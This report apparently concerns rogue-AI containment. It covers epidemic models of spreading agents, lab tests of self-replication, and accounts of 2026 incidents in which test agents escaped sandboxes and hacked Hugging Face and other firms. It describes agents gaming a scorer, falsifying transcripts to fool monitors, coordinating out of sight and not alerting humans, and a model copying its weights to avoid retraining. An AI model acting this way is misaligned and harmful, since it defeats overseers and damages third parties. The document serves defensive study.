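Suppose defenders remove every active copy but miss five dormant ones, which wake after the defences have been relaxed and R is back at 2. If each copy's line has an even chance of dying out, the chance that at least one starts a new outbreak is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 per cent. If the defences were still holding R at 0.8, each would lead to only five copies on average, including itself, before its line died out. Defenders who can't be sure they have found every dormant copy therefore need measures they can keep in place permanently. Governments would face the same problem after an emergency shutdown.

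### Epidemic models of AI agents

Several models published in 2026 apply this reasoning directly to AI agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that help one another break into new computers. The population loses a share μ of its agents during each attempt, and a successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one. If the agents work separately and each attempt succeeds with probability q, R is κq/μ, regardless of the number of agents.

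If they work together, the chance of success rises with their number, N:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much extra agents help. The population grows only if p(N) is above μ/κ, which happens above a critical size of

N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time, while growth requires 20 per cent. R is 0.5, so the test looks reassuring. Crawley and Tanaka set β at 0.035, which means that doubling the number of agents reduces the failure rate by only about 2 per cent, but a group of more than about 463 agents would still grow. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers this critical size to about 86, so the result is very sensitive to β.

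Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect, after the biologist Warder Allee, who found that goldfish survived longer in groups. It makes safety testing harder, since a small group can appear harmless when a large one is not. But it could help responders, because if they got the population below its critical size, R would drop below 1 and the remaining agents would decline without any further increase in the removal rate. Blocking communication between agents could make this easier by raising the critical size.

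The model assumes that agents never run short of compute and that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. Both assumptions favour growth. Nobody has measured β for agents that are trying to replicate. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but according to Crawley and Tanaka, it has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled tests and measuring how their abilities change, though they don't argue that today's agents are near a critical size.

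An outbreak may not require copying weights. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) models harmful behaviour spreading through messages and shared files among agents that are already running. In the simplest version of the model, R is the number of agents that receive a rogue agent's work before the rogue agent recovers or somebody stops it, multiplied by the chance that each one continues that work.

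To test how susceptible agents are, the researchers gave them a fabricated history that ended just before a forbidden action, then told them to continue. Across 20 scenarios, the four main models took harmful actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks and in 40 to 95 per cent of cases with the fabricated history. If agents in real use were equally susceptible, R would reach 1 when each rogue agent passed its work to between one and three others. But Wu and colleagues caution that R can't be read directly from a one-step test like this, and they did not observe an outbreak. They also found that a default network setting let two supposedly separate test environments exchange data. Switching off the receiver's network access stopped the exchange.

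*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of deliberately malicious messages, gives reproduction numbers from 2.0 to 4.2, but these count new infections per round of contact. The study assumes that operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents each round, so an agent stays infected for 20 rounds on average. Counted over all 20 rounds, R would be 40 to 84 at the start of an outbreak. Cleaning half the infected agents each round would lower it only to between 4 and 8.4, so faster cleaning alone would not be enough to stop an outbreak. Operators would also have to reduce contact between agents or make them harder to infect.

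They may not have to do so everywhere. In experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43 per cent of the agents infected early on passed the infection to no other agent, while the top 20 per cent caused 62 per cent of the spread. Screening what the most widely read agents produce could therefore prevent a large share of infections. If defenders can identify those agents, they could concentrate limited resources where they would prevent the most infections, as the smallpox teams did.

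### Which conclusions survive

The rule about R holds for AI because it only compares copies made with copies removed, but estimating R is harder. Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models on their Conficker data and rejected them, partly because rates changed over six years and because different settings fitted the data equally well for some countries. A rogue AI would probably change its behaviour much faster than Conficker. Defenders should therefore estimate R separately for each kind of host and keep updating it, rather than trust a single average.

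Defenders mostly don't need to react to large models within minutes, as they do with computer worms, because large models have to move their weights and find chips. A response within days could still be fast enough. Defenders could need to respond within minutes to harmful behaviour that spreads by message, and perhaps one day to models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

A rogue AI would be as hard to eradicate as a disease or a computer worm, and probably harder. Conficker survived for years after its creators abandoned it. A rogue AI could actively hide its last copies, and defenders would have no visible symptom, such as a rash, to help find them.

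## Laboratory tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves and persist

Whether a population of rogue copies grows depends partly on how often a copy succeeds when it tries to make another. Researchers can measure this in a laboratory, at least under easy conditions. They began in 2023, when the evaluation group METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested whether language-model agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. Those agents managed only the easiest tasks. By 2026, agents could carry out the whole process on practice targets when told to.

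Most of these tests measure whether a system can copy itself if it tries. They are a poor guide to whether it would try on its own, and a test of whether it would try is a poor guide to whether it could succeed.

### From separate skills to a working copy

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four stages: getting a model's weights, obtaining compute, installing the model on it, and keeping access to the machine. The tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying compute from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

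The leading models were best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI also warns that the tasks are simpler than their real equivalents, and that outside the laboratory, a system would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. A system with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. It could try again, but each failure would give defenders another chance to notice it.

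In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which describes a test that combined hacking and copying. The researchers told agents to break into a practice machine, copy a model and its scaffolding onto it, and start the copy. They had planted one easy weakness in each target and installed no defences. A run succeeded if the new copy responded to a request. The table shows the results for the first target.

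| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
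| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The success rates count only runs in which the model cooperated. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and including those lowers its success rate to 15 per cent. The samples are also small. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of 36 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 65 and 90 per cent.

Even so, the improvement between Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is far too large to be chance. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in every run but usually failed to move the weights and get the copy working, so the improvement came from those later steps rather than from better hacking. AISI had found the same weakness in 2025 models, so one of the last obstacles to replication shrank a great deal in less than a year.

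The developers of Claude and GPT keep the weights private, so Palisade had these models install Qwen3.5-122B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another company's model. The resulting copy would have only Qwen's abilities, and Qwen succeeded in 19 per cent of runs against the same target. To copy itself, Opus would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic, which this test didn't examine.

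### From one copy to many

The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the copies could make further copies. In one experiment, Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to a machine in India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. Palisade then ended the experiment, although the last copy was fully working. Palisade had set up the route beforehand, so no copy had to search the internet for its next target.

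Palisade also tested the larger Qwen3.5-122B one link at a time. The model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first link, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, again excluding refusals. The targets differed between links, so the decline doesn't show that copies get worse with each generation. At the second and third links, the agent took control of the machine in more than 90 per cent of runs but seldom got a copy working. Palisade blames most of these failures on transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room to keep track of their work, problems that better scaffolding might fix.

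A population of copies could grow even at a low success rate, because each copy can keep trying. A copy that succeeds 6 per cent of the time replaces itself, on average, if it gets about 17 tries before somebody removes it. At 81 per cent, two tries are more than enough. The number of tries depends on how many suitable machines a copy can find and how quickly defenders react, but Palisade did not measure either.

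Palisade's public simulator projects what would happen if AI agents hacked and spread as effectively as they did in the laboratory, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The website Live in the Future reports that, under the most favourable conditions, the simulator produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Palisade stresses that this is an upper bound, not a realistic forecast.

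To reach that figure, the population would have to double about every 53 minutes without running out of vulnerable servers. If each copy needed two H100 chips, as Qwen3.5-122B did in the tests, 13,000 copies would need 26,000 chips, all on servers that the agents could find and break into. Palisade thinks finding such servers, which are still rare on the open internet, is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

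### Whether systems would copy themselves unprompted

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which nobody asks the agent to copy itself. In the first, from July 2025, an agent runs as a service on a cluster of servers and must keep the service healthy when too many requests arrive. The obvious solution is to start more copies of itself. Most models did so, and some started many more than they needed.

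The researchers then told some models not to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini had copied itself in nine of ten runs, but under this rule it did so in two. When the researchers added that they would shut it down and replace it if it failed, it copied itself in three. Liu and colleagues conclude that a shutdown threat can restore a model's intent to copy itself despite a ban. For o4-mini, the evidence is one extra run in ten, which could easily be chance.

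In the second test, from February 2026, the agent must keep its service available while an automatic process repeatedly shuts down and removes copies of it to free up resources. Adding copies to the original service helps only briefly because the process removes those too. The agent succeeds only if it sets up a separate service that the process leaves alone.

Liu and colleagues tested 21 model variants, all from mid-2025 or earlier. Eighteen started new copies of themselves in at least one run, but only seven ever set up a lasting separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often, in seven of ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in eight of ten runs but escaped the shutdowns in only two. Claude Sonnet 4 never made more copies than it needed in the first test but made more than three in nine of ten runs in the second, so restraint in one setting is weak evidence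 of restraint in another.

The tests show that an ordinary assignment can lead an agent to copy itself when nobody has mentioned copying. A company could end up with many unwanted copies without any system trying to escape. Liu and colleagues describe some of this behaviour as survival-driven, but the tests don't establish that. The agents had orders to keep a service running and permission to start new copies, so a loyal human administrator might have done the same. The copies also stayed inside one cluster, and those of closed models still depended on their developers' paid services.

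Some evidence suggests that models are more inclined to copy themselves in artificial situations. Palisade cites an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights to an outside server in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. AISI, however, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests by late 2025. These findings are compatible, because a model might try to escape only when it has a particular reason to.

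Refusals are not a reliable measure of inclination either. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of Palisade's runs at the first link, none at the second and 78 per cent at the third, although the basic request was the same each time. A model that refuses a stranger's instruction might also behave differently when copying itself would help with a goal it already has.

A model could also deliberately do badly on ability tests. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for any reasoning by models about underperforming on purpose and found none. In a few cases, however, models noticed that they were in a test and changed their behaviour. Success in a test proves that a model has an ability under those conditions, but a model that fails may still have it.

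### How the researchers and the sceptics read the results

Palisade concludes that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical", as Min (2026) reported for Euronews in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts worried less about rogue AI than about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques.

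Palisade partly agrees. It discusses the deliberate release of self-copying agents as a separate threat and accepts that a rogue system would face extra barriers. A leading model would need to steal or recreate its weights, then find enough hardware to run them. A criminal can instead download an open model such as Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

The sceptics are probably right about which threat will come first, because AISI did not find that models were inclined to copy themselves, whereas a criminal can instruct them to do so. This is only partly reassuring, because a self-copying agent that a criminal releases can also become a rogue AI.

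The largest developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Palisade, Anthropic once treated it as a reason to require stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI no longer makes a model's release depend on it. The developers may have good reasons to concentrate on other dangers, but these changes leave more of the testing to outside groups, who can't check whether a closed model could obtain its own weights.

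### Defended networks and survival under pursuit

Palisade's targets lacked the defences that a well-run company would have, such as software that detects intruders or limits repeated requests, and breaking into a real machine would usually take more steps. Success rates would therefore be lower outside the laboratory, but nobody can calculate how much lower from these results. A model that succeeds 81 per cent of the time against an undefended machine might succeed half the time, or almost never, against a defended one.

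Even defenders who were watching would have little time to stop a model from copying itself. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, whereas Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and would take about 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Companies that work with AI routinely move files that large. But the 10-day figure covers ordinary intrusions at many kinds of company, and a cloud provider that specifically looked for unauthorised models on its chips could detect them much faster.

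Persistence is the least tested part of the problem, because nobody in these experiments searched for the copies. The shutdown process in the Shanghai test came closest, but it only shrank the original service and didn't search for the new one. A human administrator could have found the new service in a list of everything running on the cluster.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judges that the agents AI companies were using internally in February and March 2026 could not have sustained a sizeable rogue operation against a determined company effort to find it and shut it down. Several properties that let people monitor leading models have since weakened, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so METR's judgement may not apply to the models of December. In a better test, one team would hide copies of an AI system on a closed network, another team would try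 to remove them, and researchers would record how long the copies lasted. Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence about real defences comes from the intrusions of 2026.

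## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection and response

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked real people and companies without permission. The largest case began with routine tests at OpenAI and led to the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI eventually stopped all the agents, but it did not realise they had attacked another company until 55 days after they first accessed the internet without authorisation.

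### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. The agents still need software, so OpenAI let them use a shared server that supplies it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how agents used this server to communicate with one another and then to escape their sandboxes.

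On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that depended on online documents it couldn't reach. It attacked the server and failed, but saved a file there while trying. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. On 26 May, agents got the server to fetch outside web pages for them, which gave them internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, but OpenAI does not mention any action that followed.

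A clearer warning came a month later. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

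The agents carried on for another week, until their activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders found accounts and programs the agents had installed. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

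Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. Responders had closed one route, but the test still included tasks that agents couldn't solve honestly, and the agents still shared a server. Some of them also came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was active, and rebuilding the server didn't remove what that model had learned in training. The agents soon built another message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

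### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face held material related to their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted internal credentials from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded private data and source code.

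According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort through its security alerts, where a pattern across several of them revealed the attack. Staff cut off network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents had been inside for roughly two and a half days.

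Hugging Face then fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It did this without knowing who was behind the attack or which model they were using, so defenders can sometimes remove an AI intruder without identifying it. But the response came too late to protect the data. The weekend may have contributed to the delay, because Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

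The defenders may also have been lucky. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, found that many of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. By that morning, all the main coordinators METR had identified were gone. METR doesn't know why. The attack was already much weaker by the time Hugging Face cut off access on Monday.

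#### Commercial models that refused to help

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

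METR ran into the same problem when it investigated the incident. OpenAI's filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave METR a version without them, which METR calls crucial. METR could ask for this because it was already working inside OpenAI, but a hospital under attack probably couldn't get the same help in time.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own hardware before an incident. It doesn't conclude that AI companies should remove their filters, which also stop criminals. AI companies could also approve trusted responders in advance. Until they do, defenders will depend partly on models with published weights, which nobody can recall if copies go rogue.

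### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, while its tests were still running, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the shared server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents took full control of a machine outside their sandbox and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. A more hostile system might have used those credentials to keep investigators from seeing what it was doing.

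On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the break-in.

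Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. The companies had been in touch since 17 July, so if they had compared technical evidence then, they might have discovered the connection up to three days sooner.

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving this family of models by 23 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. But on 29 July, it shut down another version from the family that it had since found running. Even on its own machines, OpenAI took nine days after recognising the problem to find the last version. It kept the weights in restricted storage, so preventing another escape still depends on that storage being secure.

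### Where the 55 days went

OpenAI had about 45 days to protect Hugging Face, from the first unsanctioned internet access to the first theft of Hugging Face's internal credentials. In that time it had to detect the problem, decide what to do and act, but it recognised what was happening about nine days too late.

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| First internet access (26 May) to the alert after which staff let the test continue (27 June) | 32 |
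| That alert to the break-in at Hugging Face (11 July) | 14 |
| Break-in to Hugging Face cutting off the agents (13 July) | 2 |
| Cut-off to OpenAI's recognition that its agents were involved (20 July) | 7 |
| **Total** | **55** |

OpenAI lost most of this time because people didn't understand the signs or decided they weren't serious. Once staff took an alert seriously on 19 July, they began shutting down the test within hours. If they had reacted as quickly on 27 June, they would have stopped that test about two weeks before the break-in.

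Stopping the test would not have been enough, though. OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July, and agents reached the internet again soon after the tests resumed. To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI would also have needed to keep the tests paused until it understood what the agents were doing and had properly isolated them.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A day would have been plenty of time for a response like the one on 19 July. But OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, after studying the attack closely. An earlier warning also helps only if people act on it, and in June they let the test continue despite two weeks' warning.

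A new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the new monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. These measures will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but uncertainty will now lead to a pause instead of weeks of inaction.

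In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) blames ordinary security mistakes. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared server with network access. He is right that better isolation would have closed this route, and engineers have known how to do that for decades. But the agents also found several previously unknown flaws in the server's software, so a design that would stop most human intruders might not have stopped them for long.

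### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in the days before the break-in. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual cybersecurity filters.

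Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. To pass, an agent had to attack a practice target and retrieve a secret code. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the codes without attacking anything. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any code they hadn't obtained in the intended way.

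METR concludes that agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report puts more weight on their search for solutions. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented, so they could have passed by submitting the codes.

Nothing in this suggests that the agents wanted to escape for good. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, because the results would help the others. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An AI trying to survive would probably have been much harder to remove.

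Some of what the agents did would still be useful to a rogue AI. They divided the work and kept a project going after individual agents stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stolen key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* mentions "escape plans for future models" in its headline. A simpler explanation for the material OpenAI describes is that agents left it to help one another cheat.

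The agents also learned to falsify transcripts of their actions, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All the cases were small trials aimed at the automated scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, yet METR found false results in transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both can be true only if those logs are different from the transcripts METR received. The falsification matters because investigators relied on transcripts for much of what they know about the incident.

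None of the roughly 1,200 agents seems to have alerted a person. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case, quotes three agents that considered doing so, and METR found no evidence that any of them tried. This is discouraging for plans to have AI systems watch one another. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule that out, and found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

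### Cases that nobody had noticed

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

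In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so before the registry's automatic security checks removed it. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the company was real.

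The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day and had found all three incidents by the next day. It contacted the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

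The four incidents involved only seven runs. Anthropic could find them months later because it had kept detailed records of what its models did. Nobody would have such records for a rogue AI running on rented or stolen computers. Investigators would have to rely on traces left with victims and cloud companies, and the victims in these cases had seen nothing.

#### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

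In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. Even the model that stopped may have done so partly by luck, since it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from points in the original transcript.

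The same biased reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the software package incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Other new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

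Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July the company relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to keep models contained. The company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished. It has since paused some tests and training for several weeks to add safeguards, and it asks outside testers to monitor their runs in real time.

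#### A faster response

AISI caught its case much sooner. Its *Incident Report* describes an alert on 28 July about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking within minutes, and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

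The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Agents, mostly running on Claude Mythos 5, had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test and caught the activity only because its general security tools detected the traffic.

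| Case | Activity began | Somebody recognised it | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | 26 May | 20 July | 55 days | Internal alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | About 2 days | AI-assisted monitoring |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | About 3 to 4 months | Review after OpenAI's disclosure |
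| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | About 6 to 8 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| AISI's agents | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Alert about outgoing traffic |

The two shortest delays come from organisations whose security tools were monitoring the affected systems and whose staff acted on what they saw. The longest come from tests whose records nobody had checked properly. The table includes only cases that somebody eventually found, so it may understate how long such activity usually goes unnoticed. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its tests had found no agents hacking outsiders, but Anthropic's experience shows that a first scan can miss a case.

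Disclosure helped uncover more cases. Anthropic found its first three because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and its fourth because it agreed to share records with METR. If OpenAI had not disclosed, some of the victims might still not know they had been affected.

### How far the incidents support relying on response

The incidents are evidence that people can stop capable AI agents after they start to misbehave. Every attack ended, and the world had time to recover even from delays of weeks or months. Hugging Face removed an intruder it couldn't identify, and AISI needed only an hour once it noticed the problem. OpenAI was slowest at understanding the signs and deciding to act, and better rules and training can speed up both without a scientific breakthrough.

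However, these agents were unusually easy to stop because they ran on machines that belonged to the people trying to stop them, who could switch them off. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its systems, but only OpenAI could end the attack at its source. According to OpenAI, the agents stole credentials and data but did not copy their weights to outside machines.

If the agents had tried to copy themselves, the delays could have mattered much more. Twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and OpenAI's recognition of the attack. In Palisade's laboratory tests, setting up a working copy of a smaller model took no more than about an hour, so twelve days would allow nearly 300 attempts one after another. Moving a leading model's weights would be harder to hide. One of the larger files that agents moved through OpenAI's server was 731 megabytes, and a one-terabyte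 model would be almost 1,400 times as large. A good monitor might catch such a transfer, but there is little reason to assume that OpenAI's monitoring in early July would have.

The incidents therefore support relying on response mainly for systems that still depend on their developer. They provide almost no evidence about an AI that has working copies elsewhere and tries to keep them. They weaken the claim that a dangerous system would give no warning, since these agents left signs for weeks. But Karnofsky worried that people would see warnings and carry on, as happened in May and June. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed its development of leading models only after the break-in.

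## Cutting off computing power and hardening infrastructure

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could switch them off. If a rogue AI had copies elsewhere, defenders would have to work through the companies that supply it with chips, power, network connections and payment services. Those companies could probably stop a system that rented a lot of hardware under one name. Many small rentals and privately owned machines would be much harder to police, and current US rules barely cover them.

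### What a rogue AI needs to keep running

According to Gruetzemacher, a rogue AI would depend on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots to operate worldwide. A single copy needs much less: chips with enough memory to hold its weights, electricity, and a network connection to act through. If it rents the chips, it also needs money, and it may need a person to sign a lease or replace a broken part.

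| Resource | Who can withdraw it | How the AI might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cloud company or owner of the machine | Rent under another name, hack other machines or buy chips |
| Electricity | Owner of the building or grid operator | Move to another site |
| Network access | Internet provider or cloud company | Use a second provider or a mobile connection |
| Money | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Open other accounts or steal |
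| Human help | The helpers themselves, their employers or the police | Hire or deceive somebody else |

A copy stops at once if it loses its chips or electricity. Without a network connection, it can keep running but can't do much outside the machine. Without money, it keeps running until the next bill is due, so a copy that has paid a month in advance may have weeks to find more money.

### What one copy costs and who would see it

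In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 12.5 chips. Cloud companies usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so running a copy would take two servers, with 280 gigabytes left over for temporary data from the tasks it was working on.

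At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the rent would be

16 chips × $2 × 730 hours ≈ $23,400 a month.

Buying the chips would cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, as much as renting them for 21 months, so a rogue AI with little money would probably start by renting. It could also compress its weights to half a byte each and fit on one server for half the price, though this might make it less capable.

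Several companies would each see part of the transaction. The cloud company would see a new customer, its payment details and 16 busy chips. If the AI downloaded the weights, the website that hosts them might record a very large transfer. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange would see regular payments to a cloud company. Nobody would notice the power use in a data centre, since two servers use around 20 kilowatts, about as much as 15 to 20 American homes.

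All of this would look normal for a small AI company. The bank might suspect that the account holder's passport was forged, and the cloud company might notice that the customer never calls and works all night. Neither clue is strong evidence alone, so defenders would need a legal way for these companies to compare what they know.

### Responding to an ordinary emergency

Barnett and colleagues drew up an initial list of measures for an emergency shutdown, beginning with finding the hardware the rogue AI is running on.

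#### Finding the machines

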